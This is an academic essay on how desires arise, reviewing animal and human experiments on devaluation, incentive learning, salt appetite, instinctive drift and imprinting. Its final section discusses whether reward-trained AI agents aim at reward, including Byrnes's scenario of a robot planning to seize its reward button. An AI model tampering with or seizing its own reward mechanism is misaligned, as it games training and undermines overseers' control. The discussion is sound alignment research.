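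Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, find a similar problem in simple movements. If one state is both belief and desire, it cannot represent both that my hand is by my side and that I want it to be holding a mug. Giving more weight to the prediction means giving less to the evidence against it, so someone reaching for something should pay little attention to where their hand actually is. Yet people notice and correct disturbances mid-reach. Yon and colleagues also mention people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect.

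The evidence from reaching counts strongly against a theory with only one kind of prediction at every level of the brain, but less strongly against one in which different predictions have different functions. Yon and colleagues themselves suggest that a model with separate predictions about the world and about possible actions could restore the distinction.

Junker and colleagues argue that active inference has already restored it. In earlier versions, agents acted on stubborn predictions that all would be well, but agents that minimise expected free energy store their preferred outcomes separately from their beliefs about how the world works. Suppose such an agent prefers to see red and explores a world that is entirely blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere and goes on preferring red, much as Ben can be sure that Columbus will lose tonight and still want them to win. Friston and other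 proponents call these preferences beliefs, but in their mathematics a "belief" is any probability distribution. Most philosophers would call the preferences desires, because the agent uses them to choose actions and does not revise them to fit the world.

This seems right, but it depends on how the agent learns its preferences. If it learns them by counting outcomes, as on the frozen lake, its preferences and beliefs respond to the same evidence and tend to converge, so the agent in the blue world would end up preferring blue. Junker and colleagues think the theory probably needs a separate way of learning what is valuable to keep preferences distinct from beliefs, and they suggest that this could come from reinforcement learning.

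More recent defences give feelings or priorities a larger role. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, discuss a reply to the critics based on the idea that the brain prioritises some predictions over others. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, argues that we need not separate belief from desire. On Krupnik's account, a desire is an inference that begins with the agent's general emotional state and ends with how much confidence to place in particular plans. This could explain why the same prediction motivates someone on one day but not on another. But if a feeling can make someone pursue an outcome without making the outcome any more likely, it motivates in a way that evidence cannot, and critics like Klein can reasonably call that desire.

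## Do learned desires outlast the rewards that formed them?

Suppose Ben came to love the Blue Jackets because games meant an evening with his father. His father has since moved away, and Ben now watches alone. If Ben loved the team only because he expected games to bring his father's company, that love should fade over seasons of watching alone. It should last if he has come to want the team's success for its own sake.

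Reward theorists disagree about whether a desire can outlast its reward. Byrnes thinks a desire survives only while something about it keeps producing reward, so Ben's would need a new source, such as the excitement of the game. Pope and Turner think a shard can go on steering behaviour without predicting any reward. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport made a stronger claim, called the functional autonomy of motives. He accepted that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but held that they no longer depend on them, just as a grown tree no longer draws anything from its seed. His examples include a former sailor who longs for the sea and a miser who keeps adding to a hoard he has no use for.

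### When the food loses its worth

Outcome devaluation is the standard test of whether an animal is still working for a reward. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with a drug that causes nausea, and puts the rat back with the lever. The lever no longer delivers anything, so the rat can't learn from new results. If it presses less than before, it must be using its knowledge that the lever produced food and that the food is now worth less to it.

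Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, describe a 1982 experiment in which Adams gave some rats 100 rewarded lever presses and others 500. After Adams devalued the food, the rats with 100 rewarded presses pressed the lever less, but those with 500 pressed as much as rats whose food had not been devalued.

The usual explanation is that practice had made pressing a habit in the long-trained rats, so that the sight of the lever set off the press and the food played no part. If so, the rats kept pressing after they had stopped wanting the food. Their persistence is therefore not good evidence that they had come to want the food, or the pressing, for its own sake.

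Long practice doesn't always have this effect. Colwill and Rescorla found that rats stayed sensitive to devaluation despite long training if they could choose between actions that produced different foods. Klossek and colleagues found a similar effect of choice in 42 children aged three and four, who touched pictures of butterflies to see clips from two cartoons. The experimenters then made one cartoon boring by playing its clips over and over. Children who had always seen both butterflies together now preferred the one that had produced the other cartoon. Children who had only seen one at a time showed no such preference.

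Both groups of children had seen about ten clips from each cartoon, in roughly six minutes. That is very little practice, so failing a devaluation test does not reliably show that behaviour has become ingrained. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* likewise describes a form of learning in rats in which behaviour is at first insensitive to devaluation.

### Why a full rat keeps working

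A rat may also keep working for food because it has not yet learned that the food is worth less to it. Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets, then let some of them eat freely before the test. As Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) report in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, the full rats pressed as much as the hungry ones unless they had previously eaten the pellets while full. An animal has to try a food in a particular bodily state to learn what it is worth in that state, a process that Dickinson and his collaborators call incentive learning.

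Lopez and colleagues found the same pattern with thirst. They taught 32 thirsty rats to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Before this training, half the rats had tried the drink while thirsty and half after having plenty of water. Half of each group then had free access to water before a test in which the lever delivered nothing:

| State when first trying the drink | State at the test | Presses, compared with the last training session |
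|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

The last group pressed reliably less than the others. When the lever delivered the drink again, all the rats with free access to water worked less, relative to their training, than the thirsty ones. So the drink had lost some of its appeal, but rats that had never tried it in that state didn't act on the change until they tasted it.

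In another experiment, 36 rats pressed a lever for one drink and pulled a chain for another. They had tried one drink while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When they were tested with plenty of water, they cut back mainly on the action that had produced the drink they had tried while not thirsty. This shows that they were using their knowledge of what each action produced. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) lists similar results for warmth, sex and drugs.

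Incentive learning seems to conflict with the finding that animals approach food faster as soon as they are hungrier, whatever their training. The difference may depend on how soon the reward follows the action. Dayan's *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* describes rats that had to perform two actions in a row to get a pellet. Full rats performed the first action as often as hungry rats, but did less of the second, which came just before the food. Once they had eaten some pellets while full, they did less of the first action too. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* suggests that bodily state directly changes the appeal of things an animal expects within seconds, while plans with more steps depend on learned values. This could also explain why rats that are suddenly short of salt approach a cue for salt at once.

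Theories of desire disagree about whether the full rat at the lever wants a pellet. On Pober's theory it does, because its reward system still predicts that the pellet will be rewarding, as Homer's did with the Milky Way. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory it doesn't, if a pellet would no longer produce a reward signal. The rat presses less after eating some pellets on a full stomach, as we would expect if an outdated prediction was keeping it at the lever.

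Long training makes the forecast harder to correct. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995), in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, found that after extended training, rats kept pressing the lever while full, even if they had already eaten some pellets while full. The cause was the number of pellets they had eaten while hungry, not the number of times they had pressed the lever. Similar rats that were allowed to eat more pellets while full did press less. Their behaviour therefore still depended on what the food was worth to them, though the earlier result alone might have suggested otherwise.

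Under the temporal-difference rule, a short test can be misleading. The mother's arrival lost most of its value after three visits without milk only because the baby's learning rate was 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.01, the value would fall from 0.875 to about 0.79 after ten such visits and 0.32 after a hundred. An experimenter who stopped after ten would see little change in the desire, even though its value was falling toward zero.

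### Attempts to form habits in people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported the first experiment in which long training had the same effect on people as on Adams's rats. Their 31 participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until they had had enough. People trained for one day then worked less for that snack, but people trained for three days did not.

De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to produce such an effect. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. Some practised with each warning signal twice and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. On average, students cut their responses to that wrist's signal by 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist's. The amount of practice made no reliable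 difference to how well they adjusted.

The second experiment used unpleasant noises and gave 72 people 4, 48 or 96 practice trials with each signal. Responses to the harmless signal fell by 79%, and people with 96 trials were, if anything, more flexible than those with 48. De Wit and colleagues also found no effect of practice in a coin game that showed people some symbols 32 times and others 160 times, or in two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. The shock experiment alone gave only weak statistical evidence against an effect, but five failures to find one, with four different tasks, are hard to dismiss.

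Studies by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues also failed to repeat Tricomi's result. In both, most people kept working for the snack they had just filled up on, even after only one day of training. Both teams suggested that a day was long enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer the simpler explanation that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later.

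To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced snacks with money, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Of 107 students, 71 cut back sharply, and most of the others cut back a little. A larger share cut back sharply after three days of training (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55), the opposite of what would be expected if training had formed habits. Students who adjusted less tended to rate the loss-making outcome as less unpleasant. The correlation was modest (0.32), so misunderstanding the devaluation probably explains only part of the difference between people.

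In another test, responding starts to prevent the reward instead of producing it. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, could not detect habits forming this way either. People do have habits, though. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues note that well-practised responses persist when people have to react very quickly, but the same people adjust when they have more time.

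So someone who keeps pursuing a thing that has supposedly lost its worth may still want it for the same reason they always did. But these experiments are weak evidence about attachments that take years to form, because they used coins, snacks and a few days of training.

### Working for a cue

A habit cannot explain why an animal takes up a new action to get something. Rigoli therefore relies on an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, who repeatedly gave rats a cue followed by sugar water, then made the sugar water sickening. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. Rigoli concludes that they valued the cue for its own sake, since they no longer had any use for the sugar.

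The experiment shows that the rats weren't working out what the cue would lead to, but it doesn't show that the cue had become a reward in itself, because a stored forecast of reward would have the same effect. Under the temporal-difference rule, the cue keeps the value it gained from the sugar until the rat meets the cue again and nothing good follows. Rigoli accepts that the cue's value came from model-free learning of this kind, but thinks it then became part of the reward function.

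Extinction, in which animals gradually stop working for such a cue if they keep getting it without any innate reward, counts against Rigoli's interpretation. They should keep working for the cue if they want it for its own sake, rather than as a sign of reward to come. Rigoli replies that extinction may not remove the cue's value, because an animal's response to a cue can return in a different place or after a delay. Researchers have shown this for responses such as salivation, but not yet for actions an animal performs to get a cue. Even if those actions do return, the animal may only have learned that the cue no longer leads to food in the place where extinction occurred.

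Rescorla's experiments, which Rigoli also describes, suggest that longer chains of learning make values less dependent on their source. Animals first learned that a visual cue came before food, and then that a tone came before the visual cue. After Rescorla devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue but still responded to the tone. If people learn to love a hockey team through a long chain of this kind, their love might survive the loss of the original reward for some time. But the tone could also have kept its value because the animals were still using a stored prediction that nothing had yet corrected.

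### Likes that survive

In evaluative conditioning, people come to like or dislike something neutral, such as an unfamiliar symbol, because it appears with things they already like or dislike. A 2010 meta-analysis of more than 200 studies by Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues found an average effect of about half a standard deviation. The effect was smaller when measured after extinction, in which people repeatedly see the symbol on its own.

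*The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning* pools seven experiments on related ways of acquiring likes and dislikes, including through one's own actions. It found little evidence that extinction reduced them. Reversing the original experience was more effective. Only one experiment was designed to reverse likes acquired through actions, and people's ratings became less extreme in it.

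An acquired liking for a symbol persists after the pleasant things that used to accompany it stop coming. This is some evidence that evaluations can last without continued reward, since a liking based only on expecting those things should disappear. But people may rate a symbol from memory, and seeing it alone gives them no reason to revise what they remember. Liking a symbol also isn't the same as wanting it, and few people would make an effort to see one again.

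### Paying people for what they enjoy

Some experiments reward people for something they already enjoy, then stop the reward. In 1973, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett promised some nursery-school children a certificate for drawing with felt-tip pens, which these children already liked doing. A week or two later, the children spent about half as much of their free play drawing as children who had received no certificate. Children given a surprise certificate did not lose interest.

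Deci, Koestner and Ryan found in a 1999 meta-analysis of 128 experiments that this effect is fairly general. When people expected a reward for doing an interesting task, finishing it or doing it well, they later did less of it in their free time. The average reductions were between 0.28 and 0.40 standard deviations, whereas praise produced an average increase of 0.33. Judy Cameron and colleagues, who defended the use of rewards, reported in 2001 that rewards increased later interest in tasks that people had found dull.

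A simple forecast of reward cannot explain why the children drew less than before. If drawing is worth 1 to a child and the certificate adds another 1, the learned value of drawing should rise towards 2, then fall back towards 1 when the certificates stop, but never drop below 1. One explanation is that the children concluded that they had been drawing for the certificate. If so, the effect of a reward depends partly on what people think it shows about their reasons, which neither the reward signal nor its timing captures. Goal-based theories and theories that connect desires to reasons can accommodate this more easily. Still, the experiments don't show that the children's original interest was independent of reward, since the pleasure of drawing was also a reward.

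### Separating habit, forecast and intrinsic desire

Persistence after one change is not enough to identify an intrinsic desire, because habits and slowly learned forecasts can persist as well. Three tests together would separate them:

| Test | Habit | Forecast | Intrinsic desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person needs a new way to get the thing | They don't look for one | They look for one | They look for one |
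| The original reward loses its worth, and the person has experienced this | The old behaviour continues | Wanting falls, at once if the person calculates the forecast afresh and later if it is stored | Wanting continues |
| The person keeps getting the thing for a long time without the original reward | The old behaviour slowly weakens | Wanting fades away | Wanting continues |

The person has to keep getting the thing during the long test, because otherwise they could go on expecting the reward without ever finding out that it no longer follows. The experimenter also has to make sure that no other reward has replaced the original one.

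Allport's sailor does not meet the first of these conditions. He is no longer at sea, so his desire could last for the rest of his life even if it were only an expectation of adventure and good company. A more informative test would be to send him back to sea, without the adventure or the company, and see whether he still wanted to be there after a year.

The miser is a better case for Allport, because he keeps getting money and never exchanges it for anything. A learned expectation that money brings other rewards should therefore fade. But the miser also knows what his money could buy, and may enjoy feeling secure. If the government withdrew the currency and he still wanted the worthless notes, we would have much better evidence that he wanted money for its own sake.

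Allport also described a craftsman who still does careful work although his income no longer depends on it. If he takes the same care with unfamiliar tools, this is more than a habit. But he may now work for praise or for the pleasure of using his skill, and Byrnes would expect such rewards to sustain his desire. Rigoli cites evidence that people largely keep the ethical values they form in childhood and adolescence. That fits Allport's claim, but most people also keep much the same temperament and spend time with similar people, which could continue to reward the same values.

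Adult motives therefore plausibly often become independent of the particular rewards that produced them, as Allport thought, but his examples do not establish that they become independent of reward altogether. The animal experiments favour Byrnes on this point, because learned values usually change to match a reward's current worth once the animal has had enough experience of the change. Adams's long-trained rats show that reward can build behaviour that no longer depends on the reward, as Pope and Turner's theory requires. But a shard is also supposed to adapt to new surroundings, and nothing in Adams's experiment suggests that the rats would have looked for another way to get the food.

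Arpaly and Schroeder's account needs the most evidence. If the baby comes to want its mother for her own sake, learning has made her presence a reward in itself, and the baby's desire should pass all three tests. No experiment described here has produced a learned desire that passes all three. The likes that survive extinction come closest, but nobody has shown that people would keep finding new ways to satisfy them. The experiments don't rule out such desires, though, because none lasted for years or gave people anything they could care about as much as a parent or a team.

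## Can a desire arise without being learned from reward?

If wants come only from past reward, an animal should never want something it has always found disgusting. Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested this prediction with salt in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*.

### The salt lever

Robinson and Berridge fitted 12 rats with tubes that could squirt liquid into their mouths. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea followed. A second lever, with a different sound, came before sugar water, and nothing followed a third. Pressing the levers had no effect. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. When the salt lever appeared, they turned away, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

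These rats had never been short of salt. One night, after at least 50 pairings of each kind, Robinson and Berridge injected them with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of sodium shortage. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid, so the rats could not learn that salt now tasted good.

The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever. Over 80% of them also made some of the facial movements that pleasant tastes normally produce, though they had nothing in their mouths.

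Later that day they got the salty water again and reacted to it mostly with pleasure. Once their sodium had returned to normal, the lever lost much of its appeal, although they had not tasted such strong salt since the day of the test.

The experiment used only twelve rats, but essentially all of them changed in the same way. Robinson and Berridge accept that learning to approach the sugar lever may have made it easier to approach another lever, but that can't explain why the rats chose the salt lever over the third one. Dayan describes an older experiment with similar results, in which rats drank salty water and sugar water, one flavoured bitter and the other sour. When they first became short of salt, they preferred plain water with the flavour that had accompanied the salt.

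### What the rats must have known

If each salty squirt gives a reward of −1, the temporal-difference rule lowers the lever's value towards −1 over the 50 pairings, and nothing raises it before the test. A rat that relied only on stored values would have backed away as usual. Letting the learner register its own bodily state doesn't help, because a rat that has never been short of salt can't have learned what salt is worth in that state. At best it would treat the situation as new and be indifferent to the lever.

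Predicting the salt isn't enough to make a rat want it either. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that a rat could use a model of the world to predict that the lever leads to salt, but if it then judged the salt from memory, it would recall only bad experiences.

The experiment therefore rules out theories on which an animal's wants depend entirely on remembered or stored reward. It allows theories on which the rat learns that the lever specifically predicts a salty taste, and something it did not learn from reward makes saltiness attractive when its body lacks sodium. Byrnes gives an explanation of this kind in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, in which a learned predictor anticipates the taste and an innate circuit responds to the prediction according to the body's need.

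Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula in which bodily state adjusts the learned reward:

adjusted reward = r + log κ

Here κ (kappa) is 1 in the state the animal learned in, so log κ is 0 and the reward is unchanged. If r is −1 and salt shortage raises κ to 10, the adjusted reward is −1 + 2.3, or 1.3, using natural logarithms. The formula reproduces the reversal, but Dayan and Berridge say it does not explain how the brain does this. If κ raised the value of everything, the rats should also have become interested in the third lever. Their brains must have kept track of which taste each lever predicted, and a stored value does not include that information.

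Reinforcement learning as a whole is compatible with this, because a reward function can depend on need. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* applies Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic model to salt, and its simulated animals approach or avoid salty water depending on the concentration. Such a reward function explains why salt becomes pleasant to a salt-depleted rat once it tastes some. To explain why the rat approaches the lever before tasting any, the model must also apply the new reward to a taste the rat only expects.

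The circuit that does this may be fairly simple. Dayan and Berridge cite an experiment in which rats still adjusted to a new need for salt after surgeons removed their neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of a mammal's complex processing. The circuit may also work without dopamine, although dopamine release does track the need for salt. *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch* (Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues, 2026) reports that dopamine release in response to salt followed the rats' needs. In rats that received enough sodium to make up a typical deficit, it fell sharply just before they lost interest. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum, did not change salt appetite. That result is awkward for Arpaly and Schroeder, who locate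 desire in the dopamine system.

Experience can still modify an innate appetite. Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014) call the appetite for salt an instinct, but report in *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline* that drinking very salty water for a single day reduced it.

### Tastes with sickness, lights with shocks

Animals also learn some connections much more easily than others. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, let rats drink sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when they licked it. They then made some of the rats ill, with lithium or radiation, and shocked the feet of others. Afterwards, the rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste far more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

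The temporal-difference rule represents sickness and shock only as negative numbers. If rats simply learned faster about tastes than about lights, they would avoid the taste in both cases. No fixed learning rate for each cue can produce the reversal, so what a rat learns must also depend on the kind of harm it suffers. Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper, so his team repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. The rats avoided the taste after illness and the size after shock.

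Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, explains that the critics raised a valid objection, since the original experiment had no control groups. Miller and Domjan found that a shock makes rats briefly wary of any new light or sound, and that illness makes them wary of new tastes. In an experiment with several trials, this wariness could affect which cue a rat notices on the next trial.

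To rule this out, Miller and Domjan gave each rat a single pairing and exposed every conditioned rat to both illness and shock. For example, a rat that tasted saccharin before becoming ill received its shock a day later. At the test, rats almost stopped drinking if the taste had come before illness or a light had come before shock. Pairing the taste with shock or the light with illness had no detectable effect.

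Adult rats might have learned the pattern from experience, since bad food makes them ill and lights do not. Gemberling and Domjan therefore tested one-day-old pups, using a cardboard surface instead of a light because pups that young cannot see or hear. Illness made the pups dislike the taste but not the cardboard, and shock made them dislike the cardboard but not the taste. Domjan counts fewer than a dozen studies of the full effect, but together they make it very unlikely that rats learn the bias after birth.

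The rats in these experiments started with no aversion to saccharin, but they were already disposed to acquire one from a single illness. The same disposition may explain why people start to dislike a food after a stomach virus.

### The pig and the piggy bank

Keller and Marian Breland, two former students of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, trained animals for fairs, shops and television. By 1961 they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly successfully. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes some of the failures.

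Keller and Marian Breland taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, with food after every four or five coins. The pigs worked quickly at first, but over weeks or months, one pig after another began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with its snout, and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and did not earn enough to eat. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse. A raccoon trained to put two coins in a box spent minutes rubbing them together. About a fifth of the chickens trained to peck plastic capsules off a slide began to drag them into the cage and pound them on the floor.

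Each of these behaviours resembles something the species does with food. Pigs root for it, raccoons rub the shells off crayfish, and chickens break open seed pods. Breland and Breland called the change "instinctive drift" and concluded that animals learn some pairings of stimulus and response more easily than others.

If reward strengthens whatever comes before it, the pigs should have got faster, since carrying a coin straight to the bank brought food sooner. But reward learning still seems to have played a part. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) read these cases as closer to the conditioning of Pavlov's dogs, with the pigs learning that coins came before food and the coins then setting off innate ways of handling it. The signal also affects the response. Dayan and Berridge mention hungry rats for which another rat's arrival signalled food. They groomed the other rat and behaved sociably instead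 of trying to eat it.

Breland and Breland were reporting on a business, not running controlled experiments, and they picked their examples from many failures. Their observations are good evidence that innate responses can displace rewarded ones, but poor evidence about what the pigs wanted. Perhaps pigs enjoy rooting, and the rooting was its own reward. Or perhaps a pig with a coin is like Haas's chickens at the empty feeder, and the coin triggers rooting whether or not the pig finds it rewarding.

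### How a chick becomes attached to one hen

Newly hatched chicks can walk, and experimenters can keep them in darkness until the test. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Giorgio Vallortigara, Lucia Regolin and Fabio Marconato showed moving points of light to such chicks. The chicks preferred to approach points that moved like the body of a walking animal. They had no special preference for a hen's movements, and a cat's movements also attracted them.

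Chicks respond to faces in a similar way. *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that two-day-old chicks that had never seen any face preferred human faces to scrambled versions with the same colours. *A transient time window for early predispositions in newborn chicks* reports that chicks also prefer objects that change speed, as animals do when they move under their own power. *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects* reports a failure to find another predicted preference.

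These preferences are crude, but through filial imprinting a chick soon becomes attached to one individual or object. According to *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)*, a few hours of exposure are enough. *Attraction to Motion* (2005) describes how geese that the zoologist Konrad Lorenz hatched in an incubator followed the first moving thing they saw, which was his boots. *The domestic chick as an animal model of autism spectrum disorder* reports that a rotating blue box also works.

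The crude preference and the learned attachment seem to depend on partly different brain systems. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* describes experiments in which researchers destroyed a small region of the chick's forebrain. Chicks that had imprinted on a coloured box or cylinder lost their preference for it, but those that had imprinted on a stuffed jungle fowl lost only part of theirs, because something about the fowl attracted them anyway. Later experiments traced the attraction to the head and neck, and then to the arrangement of the eyes and mouth.

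In a farmyard, the first thing a chick sees that has a face and moves like an animal is usually its mother. The chick approaches her, sees more of her than of anything else, and becomes attached to her in particular through this exposure. Its genes only have to make roughly the right kind of object attractive for long enough for the attachment to form, and they contain no description of her. *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* suggests that the early preferences exist partly to give a young animal the chance to learn what its companions look like.

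This fits Turner's argument about the genome, since a detector for eyes above a mouth needs no learned concept of a hen. Similarly, innate likings might have drawn Ben to hockey, as in Sripada's example of the Lions fan, and exposure could then have led him to love the Blue Jackets in particular.

*Life is in motion* contrasts imprinting with associative learning because the chick needs only exposure to an object. It can imprint on a blue box, which gives it neither food nor warmth. A reward theorist can answer that the sight of a moving object is itself a primary reinforcer. This is hard to refute, since anything that attracts a chick could count as rewarding, but exposure would still strongly influence which object the chick prefers. Sajid and colleagues' simulated agent, which came to prefer whatever happened to it most often, is therefore a rather better model of a chick imprinting than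 of a person choosing dinner.

### Newborn babies and sugar

Researchers cannot raise babies in the dark to rule out learning, so they have relied heavily on taste. *Neonatal facial expressions in response to different qualities and intensities* reports on 23 newborns who were filmed tasting water, two strengths of sugar solution, two strengths of urea, and quinine, which is bitter. People who did not know what each baby had tasted then scored the films. Some facial movements appeared with every liquid, but others consistently accompanied one kind of taste and became more common when the solution was stronger.

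*The Influence of Taste Liking on the Consumption* reports that newborns' sucking, and to some extent how much they swallow, broadly follows the same pattern as their facial expressions. Sugar also dulls pain, seemingly through the brain's own opioids. According to *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy*, hospitals give babies a sugar solution before injections.

So people very probably have an innate reward signal for sweetness and an innate punishment signal for bitterness. But a fetus can taste before birth, and flavours from its mother's diet can affect what it accepts later, so even a newborn has some experience of flavour. Babies also differ in how they respond to sweetness. In *Intrauterine Growth Restriction and the Fetal Programming of the Hedonic Response*, Ayres, Agranonik and colleagues (2012) found that, among 16 one-day-old preterm infants, those who had grown better in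 the womb reacted more positively to sugar. The correlation was 0.86, but with so few infants the true figure could be much lower.

A newborn's face also shows how it responds to sugar already in its mouth, not whether it wanted any beforehand. The same limitation applies to the facial test for rats, which *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* traces to Jacob Steiner's work with human infants in the early 1970s. Rats with almost no dopamine still enjoyed sugar even though they no longer sought food, so a happy face is weak evidence of desire.

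There is no human version of the salt experiment. *Early Eating Behaviours and Food Acceptance Revisited* reports that newborns are neutral or mildly positive about salt, but depriving them of sodium to see whether that changes would be unethical. Like chicks, human newborns prefer objects that move by themselves, but researchers have usually had to test the babies after they have spent some time looking at people.

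### Which of these are innate desires?

Most of these findings fall short of showing an innate standing desire:

| Finding | Kind of innate prior | Stronger evidence of an innate standing desire |
|---|---|---|
| Rats short of sodium approach a cue for salt | Reward signal that depends on need, and perhaps a standing desire | They work out how to get salt before tasting it in that state |
| Rats connect tastes with sickness and lights with shock | Learning bias | They avoid a taste before any sickness |
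| Pigs root at coins that lead to food | Learning bias | They learn a new action to get something to root at |
| Chicks approach faces and animal-like motion | Learning bias, and perhaps a standing desire | They learn a new action to bring a face into view |
| Chicks imprint on one object | Learning bias | They look for that object before ever seeing it |
| Newborns respond with pleasure to sugar | Reward signal | They seek sweetness before tasting it |

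The rats in the salt experiment come closest to having a desire that was not learned from reward. They had learned that the lever meant salt, but they had not learned from reward that salt was worth having. If a standing desire can be a lasting readiness to want something under certain conditions, the rats had a standing desire for salt all their lives, because they were always ready to want it when they ran short. Arpaly and Schroeder could agree, or say that the rats really wanted enough sodium in their bodies. Pober's theory can also count the rats as wanting salt, but only if some expectations of reward do not come from past reward.

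It is less clear that the rats were trying to get salt. The lever was plain metal, and nibbling it brought them nothing. Robinson and Berridge note that in other experiments, rats newly short of salt did not take actions that would have produced it until they had tasted it again, much as full rats kept pressing for food. Yet rats in a similar state have gone straight back to places where they once found salt. A new need can evidently draw a rat towards salt without experience of relief, but it seems to have less influence on more deliberate choices.

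The dehydrated young rats' failure to look for water does not necessarily show that desire must be learned from reward, because they may not have known what came before water. The rats in the salt experiment were adults that knew exactly what came before salt. A fairer test would take a young rat that has never been dehydrated, teach it that a lever comes before water, and then dehydrate it. If it went straight to the lever, that would suggest that the earlier young rats lacked knowledge rather than desire.

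## What artificial agents trained on reward come to pursue

Engineers can read an artificial agent's reward function and record every reward it receives, but this isn't enough to predict what the agent will come to pursue. Agents that earn the same rewards can come to pursue different things, and much of the difference comes from what they already knew and what instructions they were given.

### What reward does inside a training algorithm

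Suppose a policy gradient method trains an agent that can go left or right. The agent stores a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities like this:

probability of left = exp(left score) ÷ (exp(left score) + exp(right score))

Both scores start at 0, so both probabilities are 0.5. The agent happens to go left and earns a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, the scores change as follows:

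left score rises by learning rate × reward × (1 − probability of left) = 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

right score falls by learning rate × reward × probability of right = 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

The new probability of going left is exp(0.5) ÷ (exp(0.5) + exp(−0.5)), or about 0.73. A reward of 2 would have raised it to 0.88, a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 0.27, and a reward of 0 would have left it unchanged.

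Reward only scales the update. The calculation does not require the agent to observe or represent the reward, and the agent's input might be a picture of a corridor. In a neural network, the same rule adjusts a very large number of connections, strengthening those that made the action more likely. Some of these connections may respond to what the engineer cares about, and others to something else that happened to be there.

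### Do trained agents aim at reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, concluded that agents trained on reward will not generally come to care mainly about reward. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward, like someone who would rather have the reward signal from pizza than the pizza.

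In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press updates the robot while it is processing information about rubbish and bins, which strengthens its tendency to deal with rubbish. Later the robot discovers that the button causes the updates. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again, but nothing it has learned so far leads it to seek that result.

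Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the only red object in a room is the goal, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward. Evolution similarly selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people care mainly about that. Turner's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks reward-seeking follows from the definition of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that agents will care about rubbish instead. To argue that they will, Turner relies on the robot having learned to deal with rubbish before it knew anything about reward.

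In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Programs that plan are the clearest candidates. A chess program that knows the rules, searches ahead and picks the move most likely to win is aiming at winning, which is what earns it reward.

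In most situations an agent isn't given the rules, so it may have to learn a model of its rewards and plan with that. Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that such an agent cannot use the true reward function to evaluate an imagined plan, so it pursues whatever its learned model rates highly. A robot whose model connects reward with rubbish in the bin will plan to collect rubbish, but if the model connects reward with a reward button, the robot may plan to seize the button without ever having pressed it. Byrnes expects any wish for reward itself to be one desire among many, as he thinks it is in people.

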